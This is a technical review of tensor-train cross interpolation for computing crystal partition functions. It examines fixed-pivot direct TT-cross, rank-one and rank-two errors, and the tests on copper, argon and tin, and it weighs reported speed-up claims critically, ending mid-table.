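Oseledets and Tyrtyshnikov (2010) extended the cross formula from matrices to tensor trains in *TT-cross approximation for multidimensional arrays*. Each core consists of fibres, which are rows of entries where one coordinate varies and the others stay fixed. The inverse of a small matrix of pivots sits between each pair of neighbouring cores. About dnr² entries are enough to recover a whole tensor with exact TT ranks of r, according to Oseledets's summary of the paper, *Black box cross approximation for multidimensional arrays*. In the example with 768 coordinates and rank two, the formula uses 150,332 different entries.

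Núñez-Fernández, Jeannin and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Feynman Diagrams with Tensor Trains*, describe a version that finds the pivots as it goes:

1. Choose one arrangement of all the coordinates as the starting pivot. The fibres through it define a train of rank one.
2. At the first link, let the two neighbouring coordinates vary and take the values of all the others from the existing pivots. This leaves a matrix of manageable size, at most rn × rn.
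3. Search this matrix for an entry where the train is badly wrong, scanning rows and columns alternately.
4. Add that entry as a pivot, which makes the train exact there and raises the rank of the link by one.
5. Go on to the next link. Sweep to the end of the chain and back until the errors are small enough or the ranks reach a set limit.

They also tried searching the whole matrix in step 3, and this made little difference to the quality of the result.

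For suitable functions, the method converges much faster than random sampling. Dolgov and Savostyanov tested it on integrals from the theory of magnets and found that the error fell roughly as the inverse seventh power of the number of function evaluations. Doubling the number of evaluations cut the error by a factor of more than 100, where Monte Carlo would have cut it by a factor of 1.4. They computed one integral in over a thousand dimensions to more than 100 decimal digits. Erpenbeck and colleagues point out that the tensor train also gives the partition function directly, which standard Monte Carlo does not. This advantage matters for crystals too.

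### What controls the error

The accuracy of the result depends on the pivots and on the singular values at each cut. The singular values set a limit, since no train of rank r can do better than the best rank-r approximation there. A small rank is enough if they fall quickly, as for the two atoms above. If they fall slowly, the train needs a larger rank, however good the pivots are.

The pivots then determine how close the train comes to this limit. Savostyanov extended the guarantee for matrices to tensor trains, and showed that the factor by which the error can exceed the best possible need not grow exponentially with the number of variables. For 768 variables and rank two, however, his formula still gives a factor of more than 800 million even in the most favourable case, so the guarantee is useful only if a train can fit the function almost perfectly. In practice the search does far better.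 *Tensor cross interpolation approach for quantum impurity problems* (2025) reports that when a good low-rank train exists, the algorithm almost always finds one.

Crystals are hard for the search because the Boltzmann factor has such a narrow peak. Truong and colleagues found that standard TT-cross often gave large errors or needlessly high ranks when applied to it. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the starting pivot displaces each of 768 independent coordinates by twice its typical thermal displacement. Each coordinate then contributes a factor of e⁻², so the Boltzmann factor is about 10⁻⁶⁶⁷ of its peak value. The smallest positive number in ordinary double-precision arithmetic is about 10⁻³⁰⁸ (a little less with some loss of precision), so the computer stores a zero. Moving one coordinate back to its site multiplies the value by only e², about 7, so every entry on every fibre through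 the pivot is also stored as zero. The measured error is then zero, and nothing directs the search elsewhere. The same problem can occur in the right region if the grid points straddle the peak.

Looking only for the largest errors can also work badly when the goal is to compute an integral. Núñez-Fernández and colleagues give the example of integrating e⁻ˣ + e^(−x/100)/100 from zero to infinity. The second term never exceeds a hundredth of the first term's maximum, but it extends a hundred times further, so both terms contribute exactly 1 to the integral. A search for large errors concentrates on the first term and reaches the second term's long tail late. They therefore weight each error by the volume it affects, which gave clearly better estimates of integrals in their tests.

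For a crystal, at least, the peak lies at the perfect lattice. Its coordinates are known in advance, so Truong and colleagues can place their pivots there without searching.

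## How does the Los Alamos method apply this to a crystal?

Alexandrov and Petsev call the 2025 method direct TT-cross because it applies cross interpolation to the Boltzmann factor itself. It keeps the cross formula but uses fixed pivots instead of searching for them.

### Why a search can miss the peak

When its neighbours are held still, a copper atom behaves as if a spring with a stiffness of roughly 6 eV/Å² held it to its site. At 300 K it typically moves about 0.07 Å from that site along each axis, while its nearest neighbours are 2.6 Å away. The integrand's peak is equally narrow along all 768 coordinates of a 256-atom block, so a search that starts far from the peak finds only zeros.

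Concentrated functions cause trouble for tensor trains in other fields too. *Multiscale Structural Reliability Analysis in high dimensions with Tensor Trains* (2026) describes a remedy that approaches the target function through a series of "bridging" functions, each similar to the one before. For a crystal, this could mean starting at a very high temperature and cooling in small steps. Truong and colleagues can skip these steps because they already know the atoms' positions in the perfect lattice.

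If a function has several peaks, cross interpolation that starts at one may miss the others. *Inchworm tensor train hybridization expansion quantum impurity solver* (2025) gives a small example, a function of five indices that are each 0 or 1. The function equals 2 when all five indices agree and 1 otherwise. Standard cross interpolation, started where all the indices are 0, never finds the peak where they are all 1. It changes two neighbouring indices at a time and stops once the tensor train fits the entries it can reach this way. If the function equals 0 instead of 1 when the indices differ, the method already fails with three indices. A crystal's Boltzmann factor has a similar pattern, with 768 indices.

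### A ridge of perfect crystals

For each coordinate, Truong and colleagues centre the range of integration on the atom's position in the perfect lattice and divide it into n grid points. If the grids all have the same spacing, an entry F(i, i, …, i), where every coordinate has the same index, describes a crystal that has shifted by the same distance along x, y and z without changing shape. With periodic boundaries, where an atom that leaves the block on one side re-enters on the other, such a shift does not change the crystal's energy. These n entries form the superdiagonal of the tensor, and they all have the tensor's largest value, f̄ = exp(−βU₀).

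This also makes the grid easier to line up with the peak. If n is even, no grid point lies on a lattice site, but the middle superdiagonal entries still describe perfect crystals shifted half a grid step to one side. The shift can also differ between the three axes, so the maximum occurs at n³ entries.

The peak is therefore really a ridge. The smallest example is two atoms on a line, with one spring between them and nothing tying them to their sites. If moving one atom by a step halves the Boltzmann factor, the values for three positions of each atom, multiplied by 16, are

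```
P =  16   8   1
      8  16   8
      1   8  16
```

The ridge of large entries runs down the diagonal. The corner entries are only 1 because stretching or squeezing the spring twice as far takes four times the energy.

To get from one diagonal entry to the next, both atoms have to move. In the copper block, all 768 indices have to change together, and a search that changes two at a time can't easily do that. Truong and colleagues therefore put their pivots on the superdiagonal by hand.

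### The formula with one pivot

The rank-one version uses a single pivot at the centre of the grid, which satisfies the maximum-volume rule because no entry is larger than f̄.

Let f_k be the fibre through the pivot along coordinate k, a list of n values. Now arrange the tensor as a matrix, with coordinate 1 indexing the rows and all the other coordinates indexing the columns. The cross formula gives

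F(i₁, i₂, …, i_3N) ≈ f₁(i₁) × F(j, i₂, …, i_3N) / f̄

where j is the index of the pivot. The factor F(j, i₂, …, i_3N) is a tensor with one coordinate fewer, so the same step works again. After 3N − 1 steps only fibres are left:

F(i₁, i₂, …, i_3N) ≈ f̄^(1−3N) f₁(i₁) f₂(i₂) … f_3N(i_3N)

The sum over the grid then splits into one sum for each coordinate:

Z ≈ f̄^(1−3N) ∏ (w·f_k), where w·f_k = Σᵢ wᵢ f_k(i)

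In physical terms, a fibre is a scan of one coordinate of one atom. One holds the other 255 atoms still, slides the remaining atom along x, and records the energy at each of the n positions. If φ_k(x) is the energy that this movement costs, then f_k = f̄ exp(−βφ_k). All but one of the factors of f̄ cancel, which leaves

Z ≈ exp(−βU₀) ∏ ∫ exp(−βφ_k(x)) dx

The rank-one formula is close to the cell model of the 1930s, which also moves one atom while its neighbours stay at their sites. The cell model integrates over the atom's whole three-dimensional cage, whereas the rank-one formula multiplies three separate integrals, one along each axis. If each φ_k is the energy of an ideal spring, the rank-one formula becomes the formula for an Einstein crystal.

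The form with φ_k is also easier to compute. Copper atoms are bound by about 3.5 eV each, so f̄ for 256 of them at 300 K is about 10¹⁵⁰⁰⁰, far beyond the largest double-precision number. A program can avoid this by measuring energies from U₀ and adding logarithms.

Savostyanov shows that cross interpolation is exact on every fibre through a pivot, so the rank-one formula is correct whenever only one coordinate has moved. When several have moved, it multiplies their separate factors as if the atoms were independent. In P, the cross through the centre gives 4 for all four corners, where the true values are 16 on the ridge and 1 off it, so the sum is 64 instead of 82. The mismatch on the ridge is far larger in a crystal. If all 768 coordinates shift by one thermal width, the formula multiplies f̄ by e^(−1/2) 768 times, for a total factor of 10⁻¹⁶⁷, while the true factor is 1.

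### How symmetry reduces the work

In a perfect crystal of copper, every atom has the same surroundings, so a scan along x gives the same energies whichever atom moves. Three fibres are then enough for the whole crystal:

Z ≈ f̄^(1−3N) [(w·f_x)(w·f_y)(w·f_z)]^N

In a cubic crystal the three axes are equivalent too, and a single fibre is enough:

Z ≈ f̄^(1−3N) (w·f)^(3N)

This applies to copper, to argon and to the diamond form of tin. In tin's other form, one axis differs from the other two, so the formula needs two fibres. Los Alamos National Laboratory's September 2025 news release describes a variant of cross interpolation that identifies the crystal's important symmetries, but in the paper the researchers identify the symmetries themselves and build them into the formula.

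Truong and colleagues do not state how many grid points they used. With 50 for each coordinate, the number of energies to calculate for 256 atoms is:

| Method | Energies |
|---|---|
| Full grid | about 10¹³⁰⁵ |
| Rank two, no symmetry | about 150,000 |
| Rank one, no symmetry | 37,633 |
| Rank one, identical atoms | 148 |
| Rank one, identical atoms in a cubic crystal | 50 |

The rank-one fibres all share the pivot, so each adds 49 new energies. For comparison, each molecular dynamics run for copper and argon took 20,000 steps, and the program calculates the forces on all the atoms at every step.

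In the single-fibre formula, the number of atoms matters only as an exponent, so ln Z per atom is the same for 256 atoms as for a million. This requires a block wide enough that the moving atom does not interact with its own periodic copies.

### Adding a second pivot

The rank-two version adds another pivot on the superdiagonal, where the whole crystal has shifted by a distance δ along each axis. Let a be the index of the original pivot and b the index of the new one. At the link after coordinate k, the cross formula uses the 2 × 2 matrix

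```
S =  F(a…a | a…a)   F(a…a | b…b)
     F(b…b | a…a)   F(b…b | b…b)
```

where the bar marks the link. Both diagonal entries are f̄, because they describe perfect crystals. In the other two, the coordinates before the link are at one pivot and those after it are at the other. One part of the crystal has shifted relative to the rest, which strains the bonds between them.

The determinant of a 2 × 2 matrix cannot exceed f̄² if all its entries lie between 0 and f̄. The determinant of S is close to this limit when the mixed entries are close to zero, so Truong and colleagues expect the two pivots to nearly satisfy the maximum-volume rule when the peak is very steep.

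Each inner core consists of four fibres, in which coordinate k takes every value i:

```
G(1,i,1) = F(a…a, i, a…a)     G(1,i,2) = F(a…a, i, b…b)
G(2,i,1) = F(b…b, i, a…a)     G(2,i,2) = F(b…b, i, b…b)
```

The two end cores have two fibres each. As in any train built from crosses, the inverse of the matching S goes between neighbouring cores. The weighted sums of the cores then give Z.

Suppose the peak is so steep that all the mixed values are practically zero. Every S is then f̄ times the identity matrix, the mixed fibres vanish, and nothing connects the two pivots. The train becomes a sum of two products:

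F ≈ f̄^(1−3N) [∏ f_k(i_k) + ∏ f′_k(i_k)]

Here f′_k, the fibre through the new pivot, is f_k shifted by δ, because the new pivot describes the same crystal in a different place. If the integration range is wide enough for both fibres, the two products have the same sum, so Z doubles. This raises ln Z by ln 2 at every temperature and volume, which leaves the energy and pressure unchanged. For 256 atoms at 300 K, it lowers the free energy by 0.07 meV per atom.

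The two atoms on a line show the same effect. Cooling them to a quarter of the original temperature turns the 8s in P into 1s and the 1s into almost 0, so the true sum is 52. One pivot at the centre gives 20. Two pivots at the ends of the diagonal give 36, mainly because they reproduce two of the 16s instead of one. At the original temperature, the same two pivots reproduce every entry except the centre one, and they give a sum of 73.5, compared with the true sum of 82.

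### Where the rank-two corrections come from

Apart from effects at the edges of the integration range, any change in the energy or pressure from using rank two must come from the mixed values. In a mixed arrangement, a group of atoms can move relative to the rest, so these values contain information about the coupling that the one-atom scans lack.

With two coordinates, if each mixed entry is εf̄ and all the fibres have the same sum, the rank-two integral is the rank-one integral multiplied by a correction of 2/(1 + ε). When ε is close to zero, the correction is about 2, as before. ε is a Boltzmann factor, exp(−βc), where c is the extra energy of the mixed arrangement. If ε is not negligible, the correction changes with temperature and volume and therefore affects the energy and pressure.

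The choice of δ therefore matters, but Truong and colleagues do not report it. If δ is three thermal widths, displacing a single coordinate already gives ε ≈ 0.01, and the second pivot adds little beyond ln 2. If δ is a tenth of a thermal width, the same displacement gives an ε of 0.995. The two rows of S are then almost the same, and inverting S magnifies any small error in its entries. Alexandrov and Petsev also ran into ill-conditioned pivot matrices when they raised the rank to six for an alloy, using pivots that their program chose adaptively.

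Truong and colleagues write that in a cubic crystal of one element, all the inner cores are identical, and so are all the matrices S. One core could then stand for all 766, but the cores and matrices are strictly identical only if the mixed values vanish. In a copper block with springs between nearest neighbours and atoms numbered layer by layer, a link after the first atom separates that atom from the rest, and the shift strains 12 springs. A link halfway along the chain separates two slabs, and the shift strains 256 springs, 128 at each of the two boundaries between the slabs. If the shift halves the Boltzmann factor at the first link, it divides it by about 2.6 million at the halfway link. Using one core for all 766 is therefore exact in the steep limit, where rank two adds only ln 2, and becomes an additional approximation when the mixed values matter.

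The same construction works for any rank r, with r pivots on the superdiagonal. In the steep limit, if the range of integration is wide enough, the resulting integral is r times the rank-one integral.

### From the integral to energy, pressure and phase boundaries

To compute the integral at a given density, Truong and colleagues fix the lattice spacing and generate the atoms' positions with the Atomic Simulation Environment, a Python package. LAMMPS, a molecular dynamics program, then calculates the potential energy at each point on the chosen fibres. The method uses only the energy of each arrangement and simulates no dynamics, so it works the same way with the tight-binding formula for copper and the neural network for argon.

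The energies on a fibre do not depend on temperature, so one set can serve for every temperature at that volume, as long as the grid suits them all. The finite difference for the internal energy is

E ≈ 3N/(2β) − [ln Z(β + Δβ) − ln Z(β)]/Δβ

and evaluating it takes no new energies from LAMMPS, since β only affects their conversion into Boltzmann factors. The finite difference for the pressure is

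P ≈ [ln Z(V + ΔV) − ln Z(V)]/(β ΔV)

This one requires a slightly larger crystal with its own U₀ and fibres. So for a cubic crystal at rank one with 50 grid points, 100 energies are enough for both quantities.

In the limit of small steps, the rank-one formula for a cubic crystal gives

E = U₀ + 3N/(2β) + 3N⟨φ⟩

P = −dU₀/dV + (3N/β) d ln z/dV, with z = ∫ exp(−βφ(x)) dx

where ⟨φ⟩ is the average of φ along the fibre, with each position weighted by its Boltzmann factor. The thermal part of the pressure depends on how the one-atom scan changes as the crystal expands.

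For a crystal of ideal springs, a 1% step in β makes the vibrational potential energy 0.5% too low, or about 0.2 meV per atom at 300 K. Dividing by a smaller step would magnify any sampling noise in ln Z, but direct TT-cross with fixed pivots has none.

The two crystal forms of tin must be compared at equal pressure, but the integral takes volume as its input. Truong and colleagues therefore use molecular dynamics to prepare a starting arrangement of each form at the chosen pressure. They then compute Z and P for both forms at 25 K intervals and find the temperature at which the two Gibbs energies per atom are equal.

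## What did the tests on copper, argon and tin show, and how much time was saved?

Truong and colleagues tested direct TT-cross on three crystals. For copper and argon, they compared the energy and pressure it gave at fixed densities with those from molecular dynamics. For tin, they compared the boundary it predicted between two crystal structures with the one that Calphy, the automated free-energy package, finds by thermodynamic integration.

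| | Copper | Argon | Tin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential | Tight-binding formula | HIP-NN neural network | Modified embedded-atom (MEAM) |
| Conditions | 8.94, 9.21 and 9.49 g/cm³ | 3.23, 3.35 and 3.48 g/cm³ | 0 to 2 GPa, 100 to 600 K |
| Quantity compared | Energy and pressure | Energy and pressure | Transition temperature |
| Reference | MD, 256 atoms, 4 picoseconds | MD, 256 atoms, 4 picoseconds | Calphy |
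| Rank needed | One | Two | One |

In each test, both calculations used the same interatomic potential, so the tests check the integration and not the potential.

Truong and colleagues present the comparisons as graphs and describe them with phrases such as "excellent agreement". They give no table of errors for these comparisons. The paper's only table covers the accuracy of the neural network for argon.

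### Copper

The lowest of the three copper densities, 8.94 g/cm³, is close to that of ordinary copper. At the other two, the lattice spacing is about 1% and 2% smaller. Based on copper's measured stiffness, this takes pressures of roughly 4 and 10 GPa (1 GPa is about 10,000 atmospheres).

For the reference values, Truong and colleagues simulated the block of 4 × 4 × 4 unit cells at constant volume and temperature. Each run had 20,000 steps of 0.2 femtoseconds, or 4 picoseconds in total. This is short, because copper's fastest vibrations take about 0.14 picoseconds, so the atoms can complete at most about thirty of them. Truong and colleagues do not report how much of each run they discarded while the crystal settled.

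A rough estimate shows how much noise this leaves. At 300 K, the potential energy of 256 atoms on springs fluctuates by about 2 meV per atom. If a run contains twenty independent snapshots, the average is uncertain by about 0.4 meV per atom, or 1% of the thermal part of the potential energy. The reference is good enough to expose a badly wrong integral, but it can't resolve differences of a few tenths of a meV. For comparison, when Menon and colleagues calculated copper's heat capacity from the fluctuations of its energy, they ran 4,000 atoms for a full nanosecond, five times over at each temperature. (Fluctuations do need much longer runs than averages.)

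Both the rank-one and rank-two versions matched the simulated energies and pressures at all three densities, so Truong and colleagues concluded that rank one is enough for copper. The pressure match is more informative than the energy match, because a method that describes the springs poorly can still get the thermal energy nearly right, but not the thermal pressure.

### Argon

When argon freezes at 84 K under ordinary pressure, the solid has a density of 1.62 g/cm³. The argon crystals in the test were about twice as dense. In *Stability and equation of state*, Dewaele, Rosa and colleagues (2021) squeezed argon between diamonds to 114 GPa and fitted a formula to the measured volumes. By that formula, the three densities tested correspond to pressures of about 14, 16 and 19 GPa at room temperature. This agrees with the abstract of the journal version by Truong and colleagues, which describes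 the copper and argon calculations as at high pressures, in the GPa range.

The potential was a HIP-NN neural network. Lubbers, Smith and Barros designed this kind of network for molecules in *Hierarchical modeling of molecular energies using a deep neural network* (2017). It calculates the energy as a sum of terms of increasing order, much like an expansion in pairs, triples and larger groups of atoms. The terms should get smaller as the order increases, and the prediction is less trustworthy if they don't.

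Truong and colleagues trained their own version for argon on only 425 quantum-chemical calculations. They chose the arrangements by active learning:

1. They trained eight networks on the data they had so far.
2. They used the networks to simulate a cluster of up to 40 argon atoms, with a weak force to keep the atoms from drifting away.
3. They stopped the simulation when the eight networks disagreed about a force by more than 0.25 eV/Å (measured as a standard deviation). Such an arrangement is one that the networks have not yet learned.
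4. They calculated new energies with MP2, a quantum-chemical method that includes the weak attraction between argon atoms, and trained the networks again.

After twenty rounds, they trained the final network on 80% of the data and kept 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The network ignores pairs of atoms more than 5.5 Å apart, a cutoff that includes each atom's 42 nearest neighbours in the test crystals.

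This network may not describe strongly compressed argon well. The weak force began to act 7 Å from the centre of the cluster, and 40 atoms spread evenly through a sphere of that radius have a density of about 1.8 g/cm³, little more than half that of the test crystals. Colliding atoms come closer together than this average suggests, but an atom with all twelve of its nearest neighbours at 3.0 Å may well lie outside the training data. This does not invalidate the comparison between the simulation and the tensor train, because both used the same network.

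Rank one was not enough for argon, where the rank-two results were closer to the simulated energies and pressures at all three densities. Truong and colleagues attribute the difference to the potential, a neural network that does not reduce to a sum over pairs of atoms. They say they used the argon model mainly to show that such potentials need higher ranks.

This explanation is hard to reconcile with the copper and tin tests, where rank one was enough even though those potentials are not sums over pairs either. The argon test also differed from those two in the element and in how far the crystal was compressed, and either difference could have affected the rank needed.

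Repeating the argon calculation with a pair potential at the same densities would distinguish between these possibilities, but Truong and colleagues report no such control. Suitable potentials have existed since the 1980s, when, according to Dewaele and colleagues, Monte Carlo simulations with simple pair potentials reproduced argon's high-pressure behaviour well.

The high density also makes the pressure a less demanding test than it looks. In Dewaele and colleagues' formula, the motion of the atoms contributes only about 0.6 GPa of the 14 GPa at the lowest density and room temperature. The rest comes from compressing the static lattice, and both calculations take that part directly from the potential. If HIP-NN behaves like real argon in this respect, a 10% error in the thermal part would change the total pressure by less than half a percent.

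Dewaele and colleagues also found that a quasi-harmonic formula describes their measurements well from 10 K to room temperature. Argon is much softer and more anharmonic at its normal density, a few degrees below its melting point, but the paper does not test it under those conditions.

### Tin

Only the tin test depends on the value of ln Z itself, since the energy and pressure depend only on how ln Z changes. At normal pressure, tin has the diamond structure, α, below 286 K (13 °C) and a denser metallic structure, β, above it.

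The transition is hard to calculate because the two structures have almost the same energy. According to *The Tin Pest Problem as a Test of Density Functionals* (2020), the energies of the motionless lattices differ by an estimated 10 to 40 meV per atom, while β takes up about 20% less volume. At 1 GPa, this difference in volume favours β by about 40 meV per atom, so pressure lowers the transition temperature quickly.

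Truong and colleagues chose a MEAM potential for this test because thermodynamic integration needs many simulations. They ran Calphy at 41 pressures, from 0 to 2 GPa in steps of 0.05 GPa, with one run from each structure at each pressure. Each run began with 10,000 steps to let the crystal settle and then swept the temperature from 100 to 600 K in 50,000 steps of one femtosecond.

The researchers used a rank-one tensor train and fitted Calphy's transition temperatures to its 25 K grid. They described the resulting boundary as "in close agreement" with Calphy's.

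Agreement to within one grid step of 25 K would mean that the tensor train gets the difference between the two structures' Gibbs energies right to about 0.5 to 2 meV per atom. This estimate assumes that the lattice energies differ by 10 to 40 meV per atom and that the phase transition is near 460 K, the value that earlier work found with this potential. The difference in Gibbs energy then changes by 0.02 to 0.09 meV per atom for each kelvin. The error in each free energy could be larger, as long as it is similar for both structures.

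The reference is not exact either. *A thermodynamic correction layer for machine learning interatomic potentials* (2026) also uses Calphy's methods, but with 50 picoseconds for every 150 K of a temperature sweep. Truong and colleagues swept more than three times as fast, covering 500 K in the same time. A faster sweep is more likely to leave an error that the forward and backward runs do not cancel. Truong and colleagues' rate is not unusual, though. Menon and colleagues give an example for a copper–zirconium alloy that covers 600 K in 50 picoseconds, with three independent runs.

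### How far the tin potential is from real tin

Ko, Kim and colleagues (2018) introduced the potential for tin in *Atomistic Simulations of Pure Tin*, fitting its 14 parameters to quantum-mechanical energies and forces for 63 arrangements of atoms. Using the potential with the quasi-harmonic approximation, they found a transition at 460 ± 5 K, which is 174 K above the measured temperature. This does not quite support the statement by Truong and colleagues that the potential is known to model tin's transition temperature accurately.

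The potential reproduces the quantum-mechanical method that Ko and colleagues fitted it to, which gave 470 ± 5 K with the same approximation. They suspect that the quasi-harmonic approximation causes the gap between these values and the experiment. Errors in the quantum-mechanical energies could also produce a gap this large. *Accurate Prediction of the α → β Phase Transformation Temperature in Tin* (2026) recounts that in early calculations with one common method, α was more stable than β at absolute zero by 10 to 20 meV per atom, but in later calculations with the same method and better numerical convergence, β was more stable by about 20 meV.

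So a tensor train that matched Calphy perfectly could still, because of the potential, miss the real transition by well over a hundred kelvin.

### Five core-hours against 2,560

The tin diagram took about 5 core-hours with the tensor train and 2,560 core-hours with Calphy, a ratio of 512. On a 64-core machine, that is about five minutes with the tensor train and 40 hours with Calphy. The paper has no other timing comparison.

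The Calphy figure is large partly because it covers 82 runs, for two structures at 41 pressures each. Each run took about 31 core-hours and included the switch to the reference springs and the temperature sweep, each done forward and back. With the settings that Truong and colleagues report, a run has about 240,000 steps, which makes about 20 million steps in total. Each step took nearly half a second on one core.

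Half a second per step is a long time for a small crystal. MEAM potentials typically take about 10 to 20 microseconds per atom per step, which suggests that the crystals had tens of thousands of atoms or that every run was repeated several times. Truong and colleagues do not give the size of the tin crystals, which affects the ratio because simulation time grows in proportion to the number of atoms. Menon and colleagues found that 3,000 atoms were enough for iron, and *A thermodynamic correction layer for machine learning interatomic potentials* uses about 1,000. Half as many atoms in the Calphy runs would have cut the ratio to 256.

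Calphy also has a mode that would have suited this problem better. Starting from a single point where two structures are in balance, it can follow the boundary between them by changing temperature and pressure together. Menon and colleagues traced the boundary between two solid forms of titanium this way, with one-nanosecond sweeps, and the result agreed with separate calculations at each pressure. For tin, two ordinary runs to find the first point and two such sweeps, forward and back, would take about 4.5 million steps instead of 20 million. That alone would lower the ratio from 512 to somewhat over 100.

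### Where "400 times" and "seconds" come from

Los Alamos and the University of New Mexico announced the work under the same title in 2025. The Los Alamos release, dated 15 September, states that THOR reproduces the results of the laboratory's best simulations "more than 400 times faster". Tin is the only test in the paper that could have supplied this number. Since the 5 core-hours are themselves a rounded figure, "more than 400" is a cautious version of 512. But the release applies it to copper and argon as well, for which Truong and colleagues published no timings. (In November 2026, Alexandrov and Petsev reported ratios of 420 and 500 for two alloys. The similarity is a coincidence, because they used a different method and a different reference.)

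The abstract of Truong and colleagues' May 2025 preprint already describes all three applications as taking seconds. "Seconds" must refer to something smaller than the tin diagram, which took 5 core-hours, or 18,000 core-seconds. A single integral fits. If the tensor-train grid for tin had the same 41 pressures and a temperature every 25 K, it had 861 points. Each point needs two integrals for each of the two structures, because the pressure comes from the difference between two volumes. That would make 3,444 integrals, at about 5 core-seconds each.

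The release also contrasts "seconds" with "thousands of hours". The latter can only be the 2,560 core-hours that Calphy took for the whole diagram, so the release is comparing the time for one integral with the time for thousands. Taken literally, the comparison would imply a speed-up of more than 900,000 times (ten seconds against 2,560 hours), which nobody has claimed.

The copper simulations were already fast. A run with 256 atoms and 20,000 steps amounts to 5 million atom-steps, and a single core typically manages around half a million of these per second with a simple potential for metals. The reference energy and pressure at one temperature therefore take about ten seconds. With 50 grid points, the rank-one formula needs 100 energies for the same two quantities instead of 20,000 steps. That is 200 times fewer evaluations, but it saves only about ten seconds. The saving is larger when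 many temperatures are needed, because the tensor train can reuse its energies at each volume.

Each energy evaluation takes much longer with a neural network, so reducing the number of evaluations saves more time. For argon, however, the saving depends on treating all the inner cores of the tensor train as identical, which lets Truong and colleagues use only a few hundred evaluations. A full rank-two train for 768 coordinates would need about 150,000, over seven times the number of steps in the simulation it would replace.

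### What the ratio leaves out

Truong and colleagues used molecular dynamics to prepare the tin crystals for the tensor train, but they do not state whether the 5 core-hours include this preparation. At the computing time per step estimated above for Calphy, 5 core-hours would cover about 38,000 steps, or fewer than 500 for each of the 82 combinations of structure and pressure. The 5 core-hours can therefore include the preparation only if those runs were very short or used much smaller crystals.

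A ratio of computing times is also most meaningful when both methods are equally accurate. Calphy's free energy for iron was precise to 0.1 meV per atom. If noise were the only source of error, allowing an error ten times as large would cut the work to about a hundredth. The rank-one free energies for tin may be accurate only to 1 or 2 meV, which is about the smallest error a 25 K grid can detect. If so, a much smaller set of simulations might have been just as accurate. The tensor train does not offer the same trade-off, because a longer calculation at the same rank does not reduce its error.

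The most important omission is a comparison with other fast methods. Ko and colleagues had already calculated tin's transition at zero pressure with the quasi-harmonic approximation and the same potential, using crystals of 64 atoms. Such a calculation moves an atom slightly from its site and records the resulting forces on all the others. Crystals this symmetrical need only a few displacements at each volume, and with a MEAM potential the calculation takes seconds at most.

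The rank-one formula also moves one atom at a time, but it uses only the total energy. It includes larger displacements of the atom from its site, so it captures some of the anharmonic effects that the quasi-harmonic approximation misses, but it omits the information about coupling between atoms that the forces on the neighbours contain. It is unclear which matters more for tin. Truong and colleagues compare their boundary only with Calphy's, although the 460 K that Ko and colleagues found would have been a natural first check.

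## How good is the approximation, and when does it fail?

At rank one, direct TT-cross multiplies separate one-atom scans together. This is exact only if no coordinate affects another, but in a real crystal they all do. The resulting error depends on the quantity being computed. For a crystal of ideal springs, it is zero for the energy but can reach several meV per atom for the free energy. Truong and colleagues do not estimate this error, but it can be calculated from their rank-one formula. The figures below for springs, copper and tin were calculated this way and are not published tests.

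### Two coupled atoms

Take the two atoms on a line again, with every spring constant set to 1:

U = ½(x² + y²) + ½(x − y)²

The exact integral is Z = 2πkT/√3. The rank-one formula gives 2πkT/2, the same as the cage picture, because both vary the position of one atom while holding the other still.

The free energy is therefore too high by kT ln(2/√3) = 0.144 kT, which is 3.7 meV for the pair at 300 K.

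The average potential energy is nevertheless exactly right. Both versions of Z are proportional to T, so both give kT.

### From two atoms to a crystal

In the harmonic formula, the stiffnesses of the normal modes multiply to give det H, the determinant of the Hessian. The rank-one formula replaces det H with the product of the diagonal entries of H, because each scan measures one diagonal entry. Hadamard's inequality states that the determinant of a matrix like H can't exceed this product, and equals it only when all the off-diagonal entries are zero. The error therefore always has the same sign:

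F₁ − F = ½ kT ln(∏ H_ii / det H) ≥ 0

where F₁ is the rank-one free energy. (Fixing one atom removes the free drift of the whole crystal, which would make det H zero. In a large crystal this hardly changes the free energy per atom.)

In a cubic crystal of one element, every diagonal entry equals the average stiffness of the normal modes. So the rank-one formula uses the arithmetic mean of the stiffnesses where the exact formula uses their geometric mean, and the error grows as the stiffnesses vary more.

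| Crystal of ideal springs | Free energy too high by, per atom | At 300 K |
|---|---|---|
| Two atoms, as above | 0.07 kT | 2 meV |
| Copper's structure, identical springs between nearest neighbours | 0.25 kT | 6 meV |
| NiAl, coupling between the two elements only | 0.33 kT | 9 meV |
| Long line of atoms, springs between neighbours only | 0.35 kT | 9 meV |
| Made-up cubic crystal, a third of the modes ten times softer than the rest | 0.62 kT | 16 meV |

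In the nickel–aluminium alloy NiAl, all eight nearest neighbours of an atom belong to the other element. The NiAl row comes from a harmonic calculation by Alexandrov and Petsev, who found that the coupling between the two elements lowers the free energy by 2.88 meV per atom at 100 K, and that this reduction is proportional to temperature. The rank-one formula also leaves out the coupling within each element, so its full error for a harmonic NiAl crystal would be larger.

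For 256 atoms with copper's structure, an error of 0.25 kT per atom makes Z too small by more than twenty orders of magnitude. A second pivot on the superdiagonal only doubles Z when the peak is very steep, so it can't correct this error.

The cell models of the 1930s have the same weakness. They keep the coupling between the x, y and z coordinates of a single atom, so for ideal springs they are at least as accurate as the rank-one formula. In a cubic crystal such as copper, the two are equally accurate because the springs around each atom are equally stiff in every direction. The size of the error is also similar, at 0.35 kT per atom for the line of springs and 0.31 kT for the line of hard rods. Park and colleagues also start from cells, but their tensor network keeps the interactions between neighbouring cells.

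No other product would do better in these coordinates. For ideal springs, with one factor per coordinate, Kirkwood's search for the product with the lowest free energy gives the rank-one formula again. Improving on it requires different coordinates or a higher rank.

### Why the energy is a weak test

The two-atom result holds for any harmonic crystal. Each coordinate contributes kT/2 to the average potential energy, however stiff its spring is and whatever it is coupled to, as the equipartition rule of classical statistical mechanics states.

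The simulations of NiAl show that the energy is a weak test of the approximation. Alexandrov and Petsev give the energy of the motionless 128-atom lattice as −577.3915 eV. Adding kT/2 for each of its 381 internal coordinates, which requires no information about the crystal's springs, gives −4.4083 eV per atom at 800 K. Their molecular dynamics gives −4.4077 eV. This difference of 0.6 meV per atom is the largest at their six temperatures.

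Comparing energies therefore mostly tests the anharmonic part of the potential, which is small in a stiff crystal. For argon, the rank-one energies were further from the simulation's than the rank-two energies were. The missing coupling alone couldn't cause that in a perfectly harmonic crystal, so anharmonic effects or numerical settings must have contributed.

### When the pressure comes out right

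The rank-one approximation underestimates Z by some factor. This factor causes an error in the pressure only if it changes as the crystal expands, because a constant factor in Z drops out of the pressure.

The two atoms show how this can go either way. Suppose that a slight expansion softens some of the springs by 1%:

| Springs that soften | Exact change in ln Z | Rank one | Error in thermal pressure |
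|---|---|---|---|
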